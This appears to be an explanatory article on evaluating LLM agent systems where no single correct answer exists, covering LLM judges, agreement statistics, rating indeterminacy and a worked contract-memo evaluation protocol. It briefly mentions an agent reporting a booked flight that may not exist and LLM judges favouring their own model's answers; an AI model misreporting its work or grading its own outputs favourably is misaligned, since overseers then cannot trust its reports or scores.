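# Evaluating LLM agent systems without a single correct answer: combining automated metrics with human validation

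## Agent outputs and the ways of grading them

An agent system is one or more large language models (LLMs) that use tools over several steps to carry out a task. A language model on its own only produces text, but tools let it search files, run code, query a database or send a message. The result of one step shapes the next. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

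Some agent outputs are easy to check, such as code, which programmers can run to see whether it works. But agents also write analyses, interpret evidence and recommend decisions, and competent people can disagree about whether such work is good. For this kind of work, evaluators usually combine automated scores, which are cheap enough to compute for every output, with human ratings of a smaller number. How far they can rely on the combination depends on what each grader, automated or human, can detect and how well the graders agree.

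### An agent run and its parts

Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent access to its 200 supplier contracts and asks which ones to renegotiate this year. The agent opens the files, extracts end dates, notice periods and price clauses, looks up what the firm has paid each supplier, and writes a two-page memo. The memo recommends renegotiating three contracts, beginning with a steel contract that renews automatically in June and whose price follows a fast-rising index. The trajectory is the record of this run: its steps, its tool calls, the observations the tools returned, and the final output.

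The example is invented, but firms already do similar work. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a carmaker that ran language models over thousands of supplier contracts and found agreed price reductions that its purchasing staff had not applied. The savings came to millions of dollars. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts across thousands of suppliers.

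Some parts of the run have a definite answer, such as whether the steel contract renews in June and whether the agent opened the file before describing it. Mohammadi and colleagues list measures for the tool calls alone, which check whether the agent called a tool when it needed one, chose the right tool, and filled in the right parameters. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

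Other parts are interpretive, and a grader can't settle them by looking up the answer. Examples include whether the steel price is a bigger risk than a weak liability clause with the only supplier of a small component, and whether the firm should reopen talks now or wait until it has a second supplier.

The line between the two kinds of part is not sharp. For *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax-law experts independently read 20 Italian tax judgments and listed the legal issues that the court had decided. Although they had written the guidelines together and practised on other judgments, one listed 47 issues and the other listed only 37 of those. For a given issue, they almost always named the same relevant citations. Their agreement on F1, a score that combines how much of each list appears in the other, was 97.1% for citations and 88.1% for issues. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025)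 reports a wider gap. When a tool divided legal answers into segments for reviewers, their agreement on correctness improved by 11%, but their agreement on relevance stayed low. Both studies used single model outputs, and an agent's memo mixes more kinds of judgement than these do.

### Why an answer key may be missing

An answer key gives each item a gold label, a single rating that evaluators treat as correct. An interpretive task may have no answer key for three reasons, and these require different remedies.

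A task may have several acceptable answers. Two agents could pick different contracts for a memo, and both memos could serve the firm equally well. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The solution was better for the customer than the expected one, but the test marked it as a failure. The test needed an answer key that allowed more than one answer, or criteria that any good answer would meet, and adding raters would not have fixed it.

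Qualified people may also disagree on principle. One procurement lawyer might put security of supply above price while another puts price first, and each would defend that view after reading every document. Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, had lawyers check ten procurement contracts against a fixed set of review standards. Senior lawyers agreed with one another least, with a Cronbach's alpha (a consistency measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.72, against 0.77 for junior lawyers and 1.0 for outsourced reviewers. The researchers, who worked for the legal-software vendor Onit, then used the senior lawyers' majority view as the ground truth, so a reviewer who sided with the senior minority was marked wrong. The sample is small, and the alpha doesn't show whether the lawyers differed on principle or made careless mistakes,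 but the procedure hides the disagreement in either case. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) instead treats disagreement among experts as part of what a study should explain. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating of the same item is defensible.

Finally, the outcome may arrive too late to score. The firm may learn only in two years whether the new steel contract saved money, but it must decide much sooner whether to trust the agent. A true answer exists, or will exist, but the evaluator lacks access to it. Forecasting has the same difficulty. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, get around it by testing whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. A model that gives both main parties a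 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election has made an error, whoever wins. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) deals with strategic recommendations, whose results may be private or only partly observable as well as late. The delay can also occur within a single run. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that an agent's bad decision can seem sensible at the time, with the harm becoming clear only after much of the budget has gone.

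All three conditions can hold for one contract memo. Waiting two years would help with the last condition but would do little to settle a dispute about how much risk the firm should accept.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | The output, the log of tool calls, or the final state of a file or database | Pass or fail on each condition, or a count |
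| Overlap metric (BLEU, ROUGE) | The output and one or more reference texts | A number for the share of matching words or phrases |
| LLM judge | The task, the grading instructions and the output, sometimes with the trajectory | A score, a label or a preference, often with an explanation |
| Human rater | The same material, plus whatever the rater knows or looks up | A score, a label or a preference, with reasons if the evaluator asks for them |

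A rule-based check is a program that tests an output or the resulting state against fixed conditions. For the contract agent, it could compare every extracted date with the firm's contract register. Such checks are fast and give the same result each time, but they reject correct answers written in a form their designers did not expect. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a check that rejected "96.12" because the answer key contained "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive set-up around the model.

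Overlap metrics come from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for brevity. ROUGE, in its most common form, measures how many of the reference's word sequences occur in the output. If the reference is "Renegotiate the steel contract before the June renewal", the output "Do not renegotiate the steel contract before the June renewal" contains all eight reference words but gives the opposite advice. The output "Reopen talks with the steel supplier ahead of mid-year" gives nearly the same advice but matches only two of the eight. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered both metrics ineffective for open-ended questions without a reference answer.

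Others had already used an LLM judge, a language model that grades an output from the material it is given, but Zheng and colleagues were the first to study the method systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected answers from six chat models. They then compared the judgments of GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The judge could compare two answers or score one alone, with or without a reference solution. In pairwise comparisons on the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, so two random judges would agree half the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they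 were very unequal.

An LLM judge can read a chat answer in full, but a memo on 200 contracts is based on files the judge may never have seen. Some evaluators therefore use agentic judges, which open files or run code before they score.

LLM judges also have known biases:

- Position bias is the tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the order of presentation.
- Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency to prefer a longer answer even when it is no better.
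- Self-preference, or self-enhancement bias, is the tendency to favour the judge's own model's output beyond its merit.

Evaluators can detect position bias by swapping the answers and asking again. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Self-preference is harder to isolate, because a strong model may rank its own answer first for good reason, and the 2023 data were inconclusive. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the ranks that different models gave the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, with a mean difference of 1.22 places.

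Ansari and colleagues also found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. However, longer medical answers may be more complete, and the physicians' review was unfinished. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence of bias because it compares judges' preferences with those of human annotators. It tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and ten chose the longer response more often than the annotators did. Neither study involved agents with tools.

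Human raters are the usual standard for testing the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. One person's rating is also an uncertain standard, since human raters in MT-Bench agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 memos and agree on 90. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and split on the remaining 10. If each had handed out 90 passes at random, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the memos and both failed 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

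kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each rater had passed 50 of the 100 memos and the two had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa would have been 0.80.

The correction can mislead when nearly all ratings are the same. The two experts in *From Judgments to Issues* also scored the form of 28 machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores to 22 of them (78.6%) and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. The reported averages imply that one expert gave four 4s, the other gave two 4s to different summaries, and every other score was a 5. At those rates, chance agreement is 81%, slightly higher than the experts' actual agreement. Kappa is therefore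 hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of each rating.

Some evaluations only need to rank systems correctly, for example four versions of the contract agent from best to worst. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that compares two such rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four versions make six pairs, so if a judge and a panel of lawyers disagree about only one pair, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. A judge that scores every version too high by the same amount still gets a tau of 1, so a high tau is no evidence that the pass rates are right.

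When evaluators have gold labels, they can measure a judge's two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge labels acceptable, and specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it labels unacceptable. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. A judge that passed all 100 memos would agree with either rater above on 90 of them, but its sensitivity would be 1 and its specificity 0, giving a J of 0.

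*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing in which overall accuracy and Youden's J favor different judges. Of 1,000 model responses, 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher overall accuracy (90% against 85%) because violations were rare. Youden's J, which adds the two rates and subtracts 1, was higher for the first judge (0.61 against 0.49).

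When evaluators compare two systems, the difference the judge reports is, on average, J times the true difference. This follows because, if the true share of acceptable outputs is x, the judge will on average report sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). With a J of 0.61, a real gap of 10 percentage points between two versions of the contract agent shrinks to about 6. This holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on both versions. If one version runs on the judge's own model, self-preference can make those rates differ.

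Sensitivity, specificity and J are all calculated as if the gold label were correct. If a lawyer fails a memo that another lawyer could defensibly pass, a judge that passes it is counted as wrong and its specificity falls, even though its verdict was reasonable.

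## Measurement theory: when an item has no single correct rating

Accuracy against a gold label allows only one correct rating per item, even when two are defensible. An evaluator must therefore first reduce each item's human ratings to one, usually by asking several people and taking the majority rating.

Suppose ten lawyers rate the reasoning in the contract agent's memo as "sound" or "unsound", and the form allows only one answer. Four lawyers accept only "sound", two accept only "unsound", and four accept both. These last four accept both because the memo puts the steel contract first, which makes sense if the firm cares most about price but not if it cares most about security of supply, and they haven't been told which it is. If all four pick "unsound", the gold label is "unsound" by 6 votes to 4, although eight lawyers accept "sound" and only six accept "unsound".

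If the same four had picked "sound", the vote would have been 8 to 2 for "sound". The lawyers' opinions of the memo are the same in both cases, but an LLM judge that answers "sound" would be marked wrong in the first and right in the second.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this affects the testing of LLM judges. An earlier version circulated as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Rating indeterminacy includes both disagreement between raters and cases where a single rater sees a good case for two ratings of the same item. They attribute it to ambiguous items, where the rater lacks context such as the firm's priorities, and to vague tasks, where the instructions only partly define the quality being rated, as with the word "sound".

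### Forced choices and response sets

In a forced choice, the rater must pick exactly one option. A response set contains every option the rater considers defensible, so a form with two options allows three response sets: only "sound", only "unsound", or both. The evaluator then combines each item's ratings by hard aggregation, which gives each option a yes or a no, or by soft aggregation, which keeps the proportions. With two rating formats and two aggregation methods, the ten lawyers' ratings can produce four different results.

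| Format | Aggregation | Result for the memo | A matching measure of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Hard | "Unsound" | Hit rate: how often the judge's usual answer is the raters' most common one |
| Forced choice | Soft | 40% "sound", 60% "unsound" | KL divergence: how far the judge's proportions lie from the raters' |
| Response set | Hard, with a threshold of half the raters | Both acceptable | Coverage: how often the judge's answer is among the acceptable ones |
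| Response set | Soft | 80% accept "sound", 60% accept "unsound" | Mean squared error between the judge's acceptance rates and the raters' |

Soft aggregation of forced choices preserves the 6 to 4 split, which is better than the single label "unsound", but it does not show that four of the lawyers accept both options. Those four count towards each option, so the percentages in the last row add up to more than 100.

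Guerdan and colleagues argue that a judge should match people's response sets, because the user of the scores can then decide what to do with doubtful items. A content moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading. A firm might send a memo back if 30% of its lawyers would accept "unsound" as a rating, or only if 70% would. When raters must choose a single rating, each has already resolved the doubtful items by their own habit.

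Their model divides the variation in ratings into three parts. The first is the raters' real interpretations, meaning the response sets they would give after careful reading. The second is rater error, which changes some of those sets, and the third is the effect of having to choose:

forced-choice votes = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each response set, the table E gives the chances that error turns one set into another, and the table F gives the chances that a rater with a given set picks each option. For the ten lawyers, θ is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), in the order only "sound", only "unsound" and both. Under F, everyone who accepts both picks "unsound", so without error the vote shares are 0.4 for "sound" and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for "unsound". If one lawyer who would accept only "sound" misreads a date and accepts only "unsound", the shares in θ become (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The vote is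 then 7 to 3 for "unsound", even though only two of the ten lawyers would reject "sound" on a careful reading.

The model assumes that, for any one item, error and being forced to choose affect all raters' ratings in the same way. This simplifies the mathematics, but a cautious senior lawyer and a hurried junior one may well differ in the errors they make and in how they respond to a forced choice.

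### What the votes cannot reveal

Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can recover raters' response sets from forced choices alone only when the task is fully specified, meaning that the form has one option for every response set a rater could hold. This identifiability theorem holds even if raters never make mistakes.

A form with two options yields two shares, but the evaluator wants to know three: the share who accept only "sound", the share who accept only "unsound", and the share who accept both. A 6 to 4 vote against the memo could come from the ten lawyers above, or from six who accept only "unsound" and four who accept only "sound". Any of the six who voted "unsound" might also have accepted "sound", so the true share who accept "sound" could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Extra raters don't narrow this range, because a 600 to 400 vote among a thousand lawyers leaves it just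 as wide. A third option, "both are defensible", solves the problem if the instructions tell raters to pick it whenever they would accept both answers.

Evaluators often compare several candidate judges on one measure of agreement and choose the one that scores highest. Guerdan and colleagues' second theorem shows that, unless one measure always rises when another does, the two will rank judges in different orders for some combination of judges and human ratings.

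The memo provides such a combination. Suppose the evaluator runs each judge on it many times. Judge A has the same mix of response sets as the lawyers, but it picks "sound" whenever it accepts both. Its usual answer is therefore "sound", and it scores 0 against the gold label, "unsound". Judge B accepts only "unsound" on every run and scores 1. The order reverses when the judges are scored on response sets. Judge A has no error, while B accepts "sound" 0% of the time, compared with the lawyers' 80%, and "unsound" 100% of the time, compared with their 60%. The squared differences for B add up to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

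The theorem establishes that reversals can happen, but not how often they do.

### How often the wrong judge wins

Guerdan and colleagues simulated 100 items and 50 judges whose response sets differed from the human ones by varying amounts. They measured each judge's decision consistency, which is the share of items on which applying a threshold to the judge's ratings gives the same decision as applying it to the human response sets. Selecting judges by any of the agreement measures worked about equally well when the task was fully specified, or when people and judges tended to resolve doubtful items in the same direction. When they tended to resolve them in opposite directions, selecting by hit rate or similar measures led to poor judges. In one such setting, several judges tied for the best hit rate but differed in decision consistency.

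An evaluator can't tell from forced choices alone whether people and a judge lean in opposite directions on doubtful items. High agreement with a gold label is therefore weak evidence about the judge unless the evaluator also knows how people and the judge handle those items.

The number of ratings per item mattered too. On a fully specified task, one rating per item was enough to choose judges as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on an underspecified task. In the first version of the paper, going from one rating to three helped more than any other change the researchers simulated. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or suppress an item differed from the whole rater population's 30% of the time. The later version still warns that one to three ratings are too few to capture indeterminacy, whatever measure the evaluator uses.

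Asking three lawyers instead of one reduces errors a lot on fairly clear items but very little on close ones. Suppose a firm sends a memo back if at least half of all qualified lawyers would accept the rating "unsound". If 80% would accept it, asking one randomly chosen lawyer which ratings they would accept gives the wrong decision 20% of the time, and taking the majority of three lawyers gives it about 10% of the time. If only 60% would accept it, one lawyer gives the wrong decision 40% of the time and a majority of three gives it 35% of the time. Even a panel of 25 would be wrong about 15% of the time.

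### The toxicity case study

The researchers also used real ratings, including those in Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Those raters had made forced choices, and the data merged "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody had recorded their response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues had to make an assumption: a number, β, for the chance that a rater who gave this merged answer would also have accepted "toxic". They then varied it. The first version of the paper compared five judges, and two of them changed places:

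| Assumed β | Decision consistency of Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Decision consistency of Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Hit rate selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 at every value of β, because the forced choices don't change with β. At β = 0.3, that model's consistency was 0.55 when 0.84 was available, a loss of 34.5%. But the response-set measure, mean squared error, also failed in part of the range. At β = 0, it selected Mistral Small, whose decisions matched the human ones on only 6% of comments.

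The table also implies that Mistral Small flagged at least 94% of the comments as toxic. Its decisions matched the human ones on every comment at β = 0.4 but on only 6% at β = 0, and raising β can only change a human decision from "not toxic" to "toxic". At β = 0.4, a judge that called everything toxic would have done almost as well. The reversal is real, but it is between a judge that distinguishes between comments and one that hardly does, on data where the assumption moves nearly every comment across the threshold.

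Which row is closest to the truth depends on a number that nobody measured. The researchers used the judges' answers to the two formats as a guide, which gave values of 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.44 for Mistral Small, and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three. They considered 0.3 or more plausible for people because the two judges with values that high were also the closest to the human ratings. This is weak support, since judges and people may treat doubtful items differently.

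It would be better to ask some human raters for both a forced choice and a response set. In a test on modelled ratings, 200 such pairs, one per item, worked well for converting the remaining forced choices into response sets. The test assumed that the same conversion applies to every item.

The assumption also changes the evaluation of the system that produced the text. With the threshold set at half the raters, raising β from 0 to just 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

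In the conference version, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges selected by forced choice performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In a preprint with eight models, the largest gap again came from the toxicity task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first on forced choices, but its consistency was 30% lower than that of Mistral Small, which ranked first on response sets and seventh on forced choices. The researchers had deliberately sampled toxicity comments on which the original raters disagreed, so the gap could be much smaller on an ordinary mix of comments.

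All 11 tasks involve single texts or short exchanges, such as news summaries, pairs of sentences and replies in a conversation. None involves an agent's trajectory. The models are also several generations old. Their age doesn't affect the theorems, but a newer judge may treat doubtful items differently, which could change the 31% figure.

Response sets also have practical limits. A five-point scale allows 31 possible sets, far too many to estimate from the eight ratings for each news summary, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced the scale to two options. Their method doesn't cover continuous scores or written comments. They expect that raters could find it easier to select both answers on a yes/no form than to agonise over one, but that a form with many options would take longer. They did not test either expectation on human raters.

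### Defining "sound" before scoring it

Response sets can show that lawyers read "sound" differently, but not which reading the firm should use. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate generative AI face a problem that social scientists have worked on for decades. Social scientists measure concepts such as ideology and democracy even though they are abstract, contested and impossible to observe directly. The central concern is construct validity, the extent to which a score measures the concept it is meant to.

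Their framework, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things a rater can observe. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce scores, such as rating guidelines, a judge's prompt, or a rule for adding up points. The measurements are the scores.

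For the contract memo, the background concept of sound reasoning might include logic, completeness, commercial sense and suitable caution. A systematized version could require that each recommendation be based on a contract clause, that the clause support the recommendation, and that the memo give a reason for rejecting the strongest alternative. The evaluator would write a form for the lawyers and a prompt for the LLM judge only after settling on a systematized version.

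According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, as with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both start from a broad definition that crowdworkers had to interpret for themselves. One open question was whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Adding crowdworkers would only give a more precise estimate of how often people answer each way.

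A separate definition also lets more people take part. A purchasing director can say whether a good memo must discuss the alternatives, but would struggle to find that decision in a judge's prompt or a scoring program. Separating the definition also helps the evaluator see what to fix when the lawyers disagree. The definition needs work if they want different things from a memo, but the guidelines or the training need work if they agree on the definition and apply it differently.

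Many evaluators would reply that they already check their judge against a labelled dataset. Wallach and colleagues answer that this covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels need checking too. They describe several other kinds of evidence, four of which apply readily to the memo:

- Content validity: whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and whether informed people contest it.
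- Convergent validity: whether the scores resemble those from another instrument that evaluators have already validated, such as a detailed review by outside counsel.
- Discriminant validity: whether the scores differ from measurements of something else. If "soundness" scores rise and fall with the length of the memo, the judge may be measuring length.
- Predictive validity: whether the scores predict something outside the rating task, such as how often the purchasing director overrules the memo.

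Wallach and colleagues cite research that found such a failure, in which scores for mathematical reasoning correlated with how often specific numbers appeared in a model's training data. A judge could agree perfectly with that test's answer key without revealing the problem.

The paper is a position paper and contains no experiment showing that evaluators get better results when they define their concepts first. It also acknowledges that there is no definitive standard for when a measurement is valid enough. The argument is strongest for interpretive work, where the choice of definition can decide which agent scores higher. It matters less for factual checks, such as whether the steel contract renews in June.

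### Is the disagreement just careless rating?

Some disagreement between raters is certainly error, and the experiments that measure how far experts differ rarely separate error from differences of interpretation. A sceptic could say that most disagreement comes from tired, rushed or poorly trained raters, and that the firm would get one correct label per memo if it hired better lawyers and discarded the sloppy ratings.

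Guerdan and colleagues also simulated rater error. Even when raters had a 30% chance of reporting a response set other than their own, the errors usually affected the choice of judge less than the forced-choice format did. All the candidate judges are compared with the same flawed human ratings, so the flaws tend to harm them about equally. But judges resolve doubtful items differently, and a forced choice favors those that happen to resolve them as the human raters do.

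This result depends on the simulation's design, in which the judges' departures from the human ratings were random and unrelated to the raters' mistakes. The researchers also derive the condition under which rater error reverses a ranking of judges, and real judges could meet it. If confident prose misleads both the lawyers and one of the judges, that judge will look better than it is. Rater error distorted estimates of how many outputs have a given property more than it distorted the rankings, especially when the mistakes went mostly in one direction. An evaluator who wants the memos' pass rate therefore has more reason to worry about careless raters than one who only wants to choose a judge. A statistical correction based on the same human labels would carry the error over.

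Evaluators can estimate how much of the disagreement is careless by having raters repeat some of their ratings in the response-set format. In the model, a rater's true response set is the one they would give consistently when working with care. A lawyer who misread a date will probably change the rating on a second, careful reading, while a lawyer who accepts both answers should accept both again, even though a forced choice might come out differently each time. This check would miss a mistake that a lawyer makes both times.

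Another version of the objection is that the problem lies in the task rather than the raters, so if lawyers disagree about "sound", the firm should write better instructions. Better instructions do remove some of the indeterminacy. Defining "sound" addresses its vagueness, and stating that the firm puts security of supply first addresses one important ambiguity. Several of the four lawyers who accepted both answers might then accept only one.

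Some indeterminacy will remain. The firm may not have decided how much it would pay for a safer supplier, in which case the lawyers have no policy to apply. People who want different things from the memo can also dispute any definition the firm adopts. Adding a "both are defensible" option to the form makes the task fully specified in the technical sense, but it records the indeterminacy without removing it.

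Stricter instructions can also increase agreement while making the ratings less valid. If the firm defined a sound memo as one in which every claim cites a contract clause, the ten lawyers would probably agree on nearly every memo, but they would have to pass a fully cited memo even if it recommended renegotiating the wrong contract.

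## How a combined evaluation is designed, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer has extended the contract agent to all its plants, and in one quarter the agent writes 2,000 memos, each on a different batch of contracts. The manufacturer wants to know what share of the memos are sound, and whether an LLM judge could do some of the lawyers' grading. Its lawyers have time to grade 200 memos. A full protocol has nine steps, each guarding against a particular error.

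| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the memo into checkable and interpretive parts | Good prose makes up for a wrong date in one overall score |
| 2. Write the rubric with lawyers | The scores measure the wrong quality, or standards shift halfway |
| 3. Run rule-based checks and the judge on all 2,000 memos | Rare failures never appear in the human sample |
| 4. Draw 200 memos at random, with extra ones from risky groups | The sample is unusually easy, or has too few risky cases |
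| 5. Collect blind, independent ratings | Raters copy the judge or one another |
| 6. Compare the lawyers with one another, then the judge with the lawyers | The judge takes the blame for disagreement among people |
| 7. Correct the judge's pass rate | The judge's bias passes for the agent's quality |
| 8. Send uncertain memos to experts | The firm acts on doubtful verdicts |
| 9. Repeat the human sample after a change | The firm relies on outdated error rates |

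Experiments support several of these steps, though few of them involved agents. The rules for sampling and escalation rest mainly on arithmetic.

### Splitting the memo and writing the rubric

Rule-based checks cover the parts of a memo that have a definite answer, and the judge and the lawyers grade only the interpretive parts.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners make this kind of division. The practitioners checked the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several programs or judge prompts for each, and kept those that best matched the participant's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Participants preferred programs for checking formatting, counts and required phrases, and an LLM judge for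 vaguer qualities. Several did not trust their own grades for criteria such as word count.

The study's main finding was that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs wanted to require only that most were. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful, but it did not stop the drift.

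A study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes on a simple task can show that criteria drift happens, but not how much it changes the scores. Still, guarding against it takes little work. The lawyers could grade 40 memos from the agent's trial period, discuss their disagreements, revise the rubric, and grade the same 40 again under the final version. The firm would then freeze the rubric before anyone rated the 200. Otherwise, memos rated in the first and third weeks could be held to different standards.

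Drift can reflect learning, but it can also lower the evaluators' standards. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so to fit the model's output. Lawyers who read 40 memos that never discuss alternatives might likewise stop expecting that discussion. To limit this, the lawyers could list a few essential requirements before they see any output and record a reason for each later change.

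Later work automates part of the revision. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) added criteria during a model's training as new errors appeared, and many of the additions concerned evidence and practical feasibility. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) starts from experts' inline comments. One model uses the current rubric to predict what the expert would write, and another revises the rubric where the prediction fails. *Rubricon* (2026) generates responses meant to satisfy the rubric, turns their remaining faults into new criteria, and removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can meet. This would help with a rubric that rewards citing clauses but not choosing the right contract. Lawyers still have to decide whether a proposed criterion describes a good memo.

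A judge may not follow even a good rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the responses unchanged, so a judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts. Gemma did so in only 16.8% of the pairs and Llama in 32.2%. The firm can run the same test on a few trial memos before it relies on its own judge.

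### What the judge must be shown

A memo can misquote a contract and still read as fluent and careful. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much a judge misses when it can't see the source. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost, although one gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the reply when it also saw the passages.

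The researchers then gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. The judges' balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Youden's J was 0.17 for the best judge without the document and 0.55 for the worst judge with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

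Other changes to the judge's material had mixed effects:

| What the judge received | Effect |
|---|---|
| The source for a different question | False alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9 |
| A correct reference summary beside the news article | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618 |
| The reference answer in place of the source, for questions with one answer | Balanced accuracy rose from 0.852 to 0.919 |
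| Only the source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text | The share of errors found fell from 92.7% to 90.8%, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 |
| Numbered source sentences, with a citation required for each error | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and the share of errors found fell by half a point |

Kumar and colleagues think the reference summary did harm because news articles have many acceptable summaries. The judge treated a correct sentence as an error if the reference left it out. By the same reasoning, a senior lawyer's model memo would be a poor standard for judging the interpretive parts of the agent's memo, though the contract register is a good standard for checking the dates.

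The judge should therefore see the clauses behind each claim and cite a clause for every error it reports. But these clauses can't show that the memo left out a contract it should have mentioned, so the judge also needs a list of every contract in the batch with its main terms, or tools to open the files itself.

All these experiments used single outputs. On long documents, including the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, which is a reason for caution about giving a judge a trajectory of several hundred steps. The comparison with and without the source is the strongest result, because it relies on human labels and the gain appeared in all 11 parts of the dataset. The last two rows of the table come from one run on 166 answers. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, recorded their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they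 had set.

### Choosing the judge's model and prompt

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched 4,480 judge configurations combining 80 prompts, seven open models, four temperature settings (which control randomness), and the option of showing two answers in one order or in both. They tried every configuration on 400 comparisons of chat answers, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 of those on 3,548. They estimate that the search cost about $2,000, compared with about $2 million using earlier methods.

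The judge's output format mattered almost as much as the model. Scoring each of the two answers from 0 to 10 worked best. Averaging the verdicts from both orders of the answers also helped, but asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered agreement with people. This is consistent with the benefit of citations, since a general explanation need not refer to any evidence.

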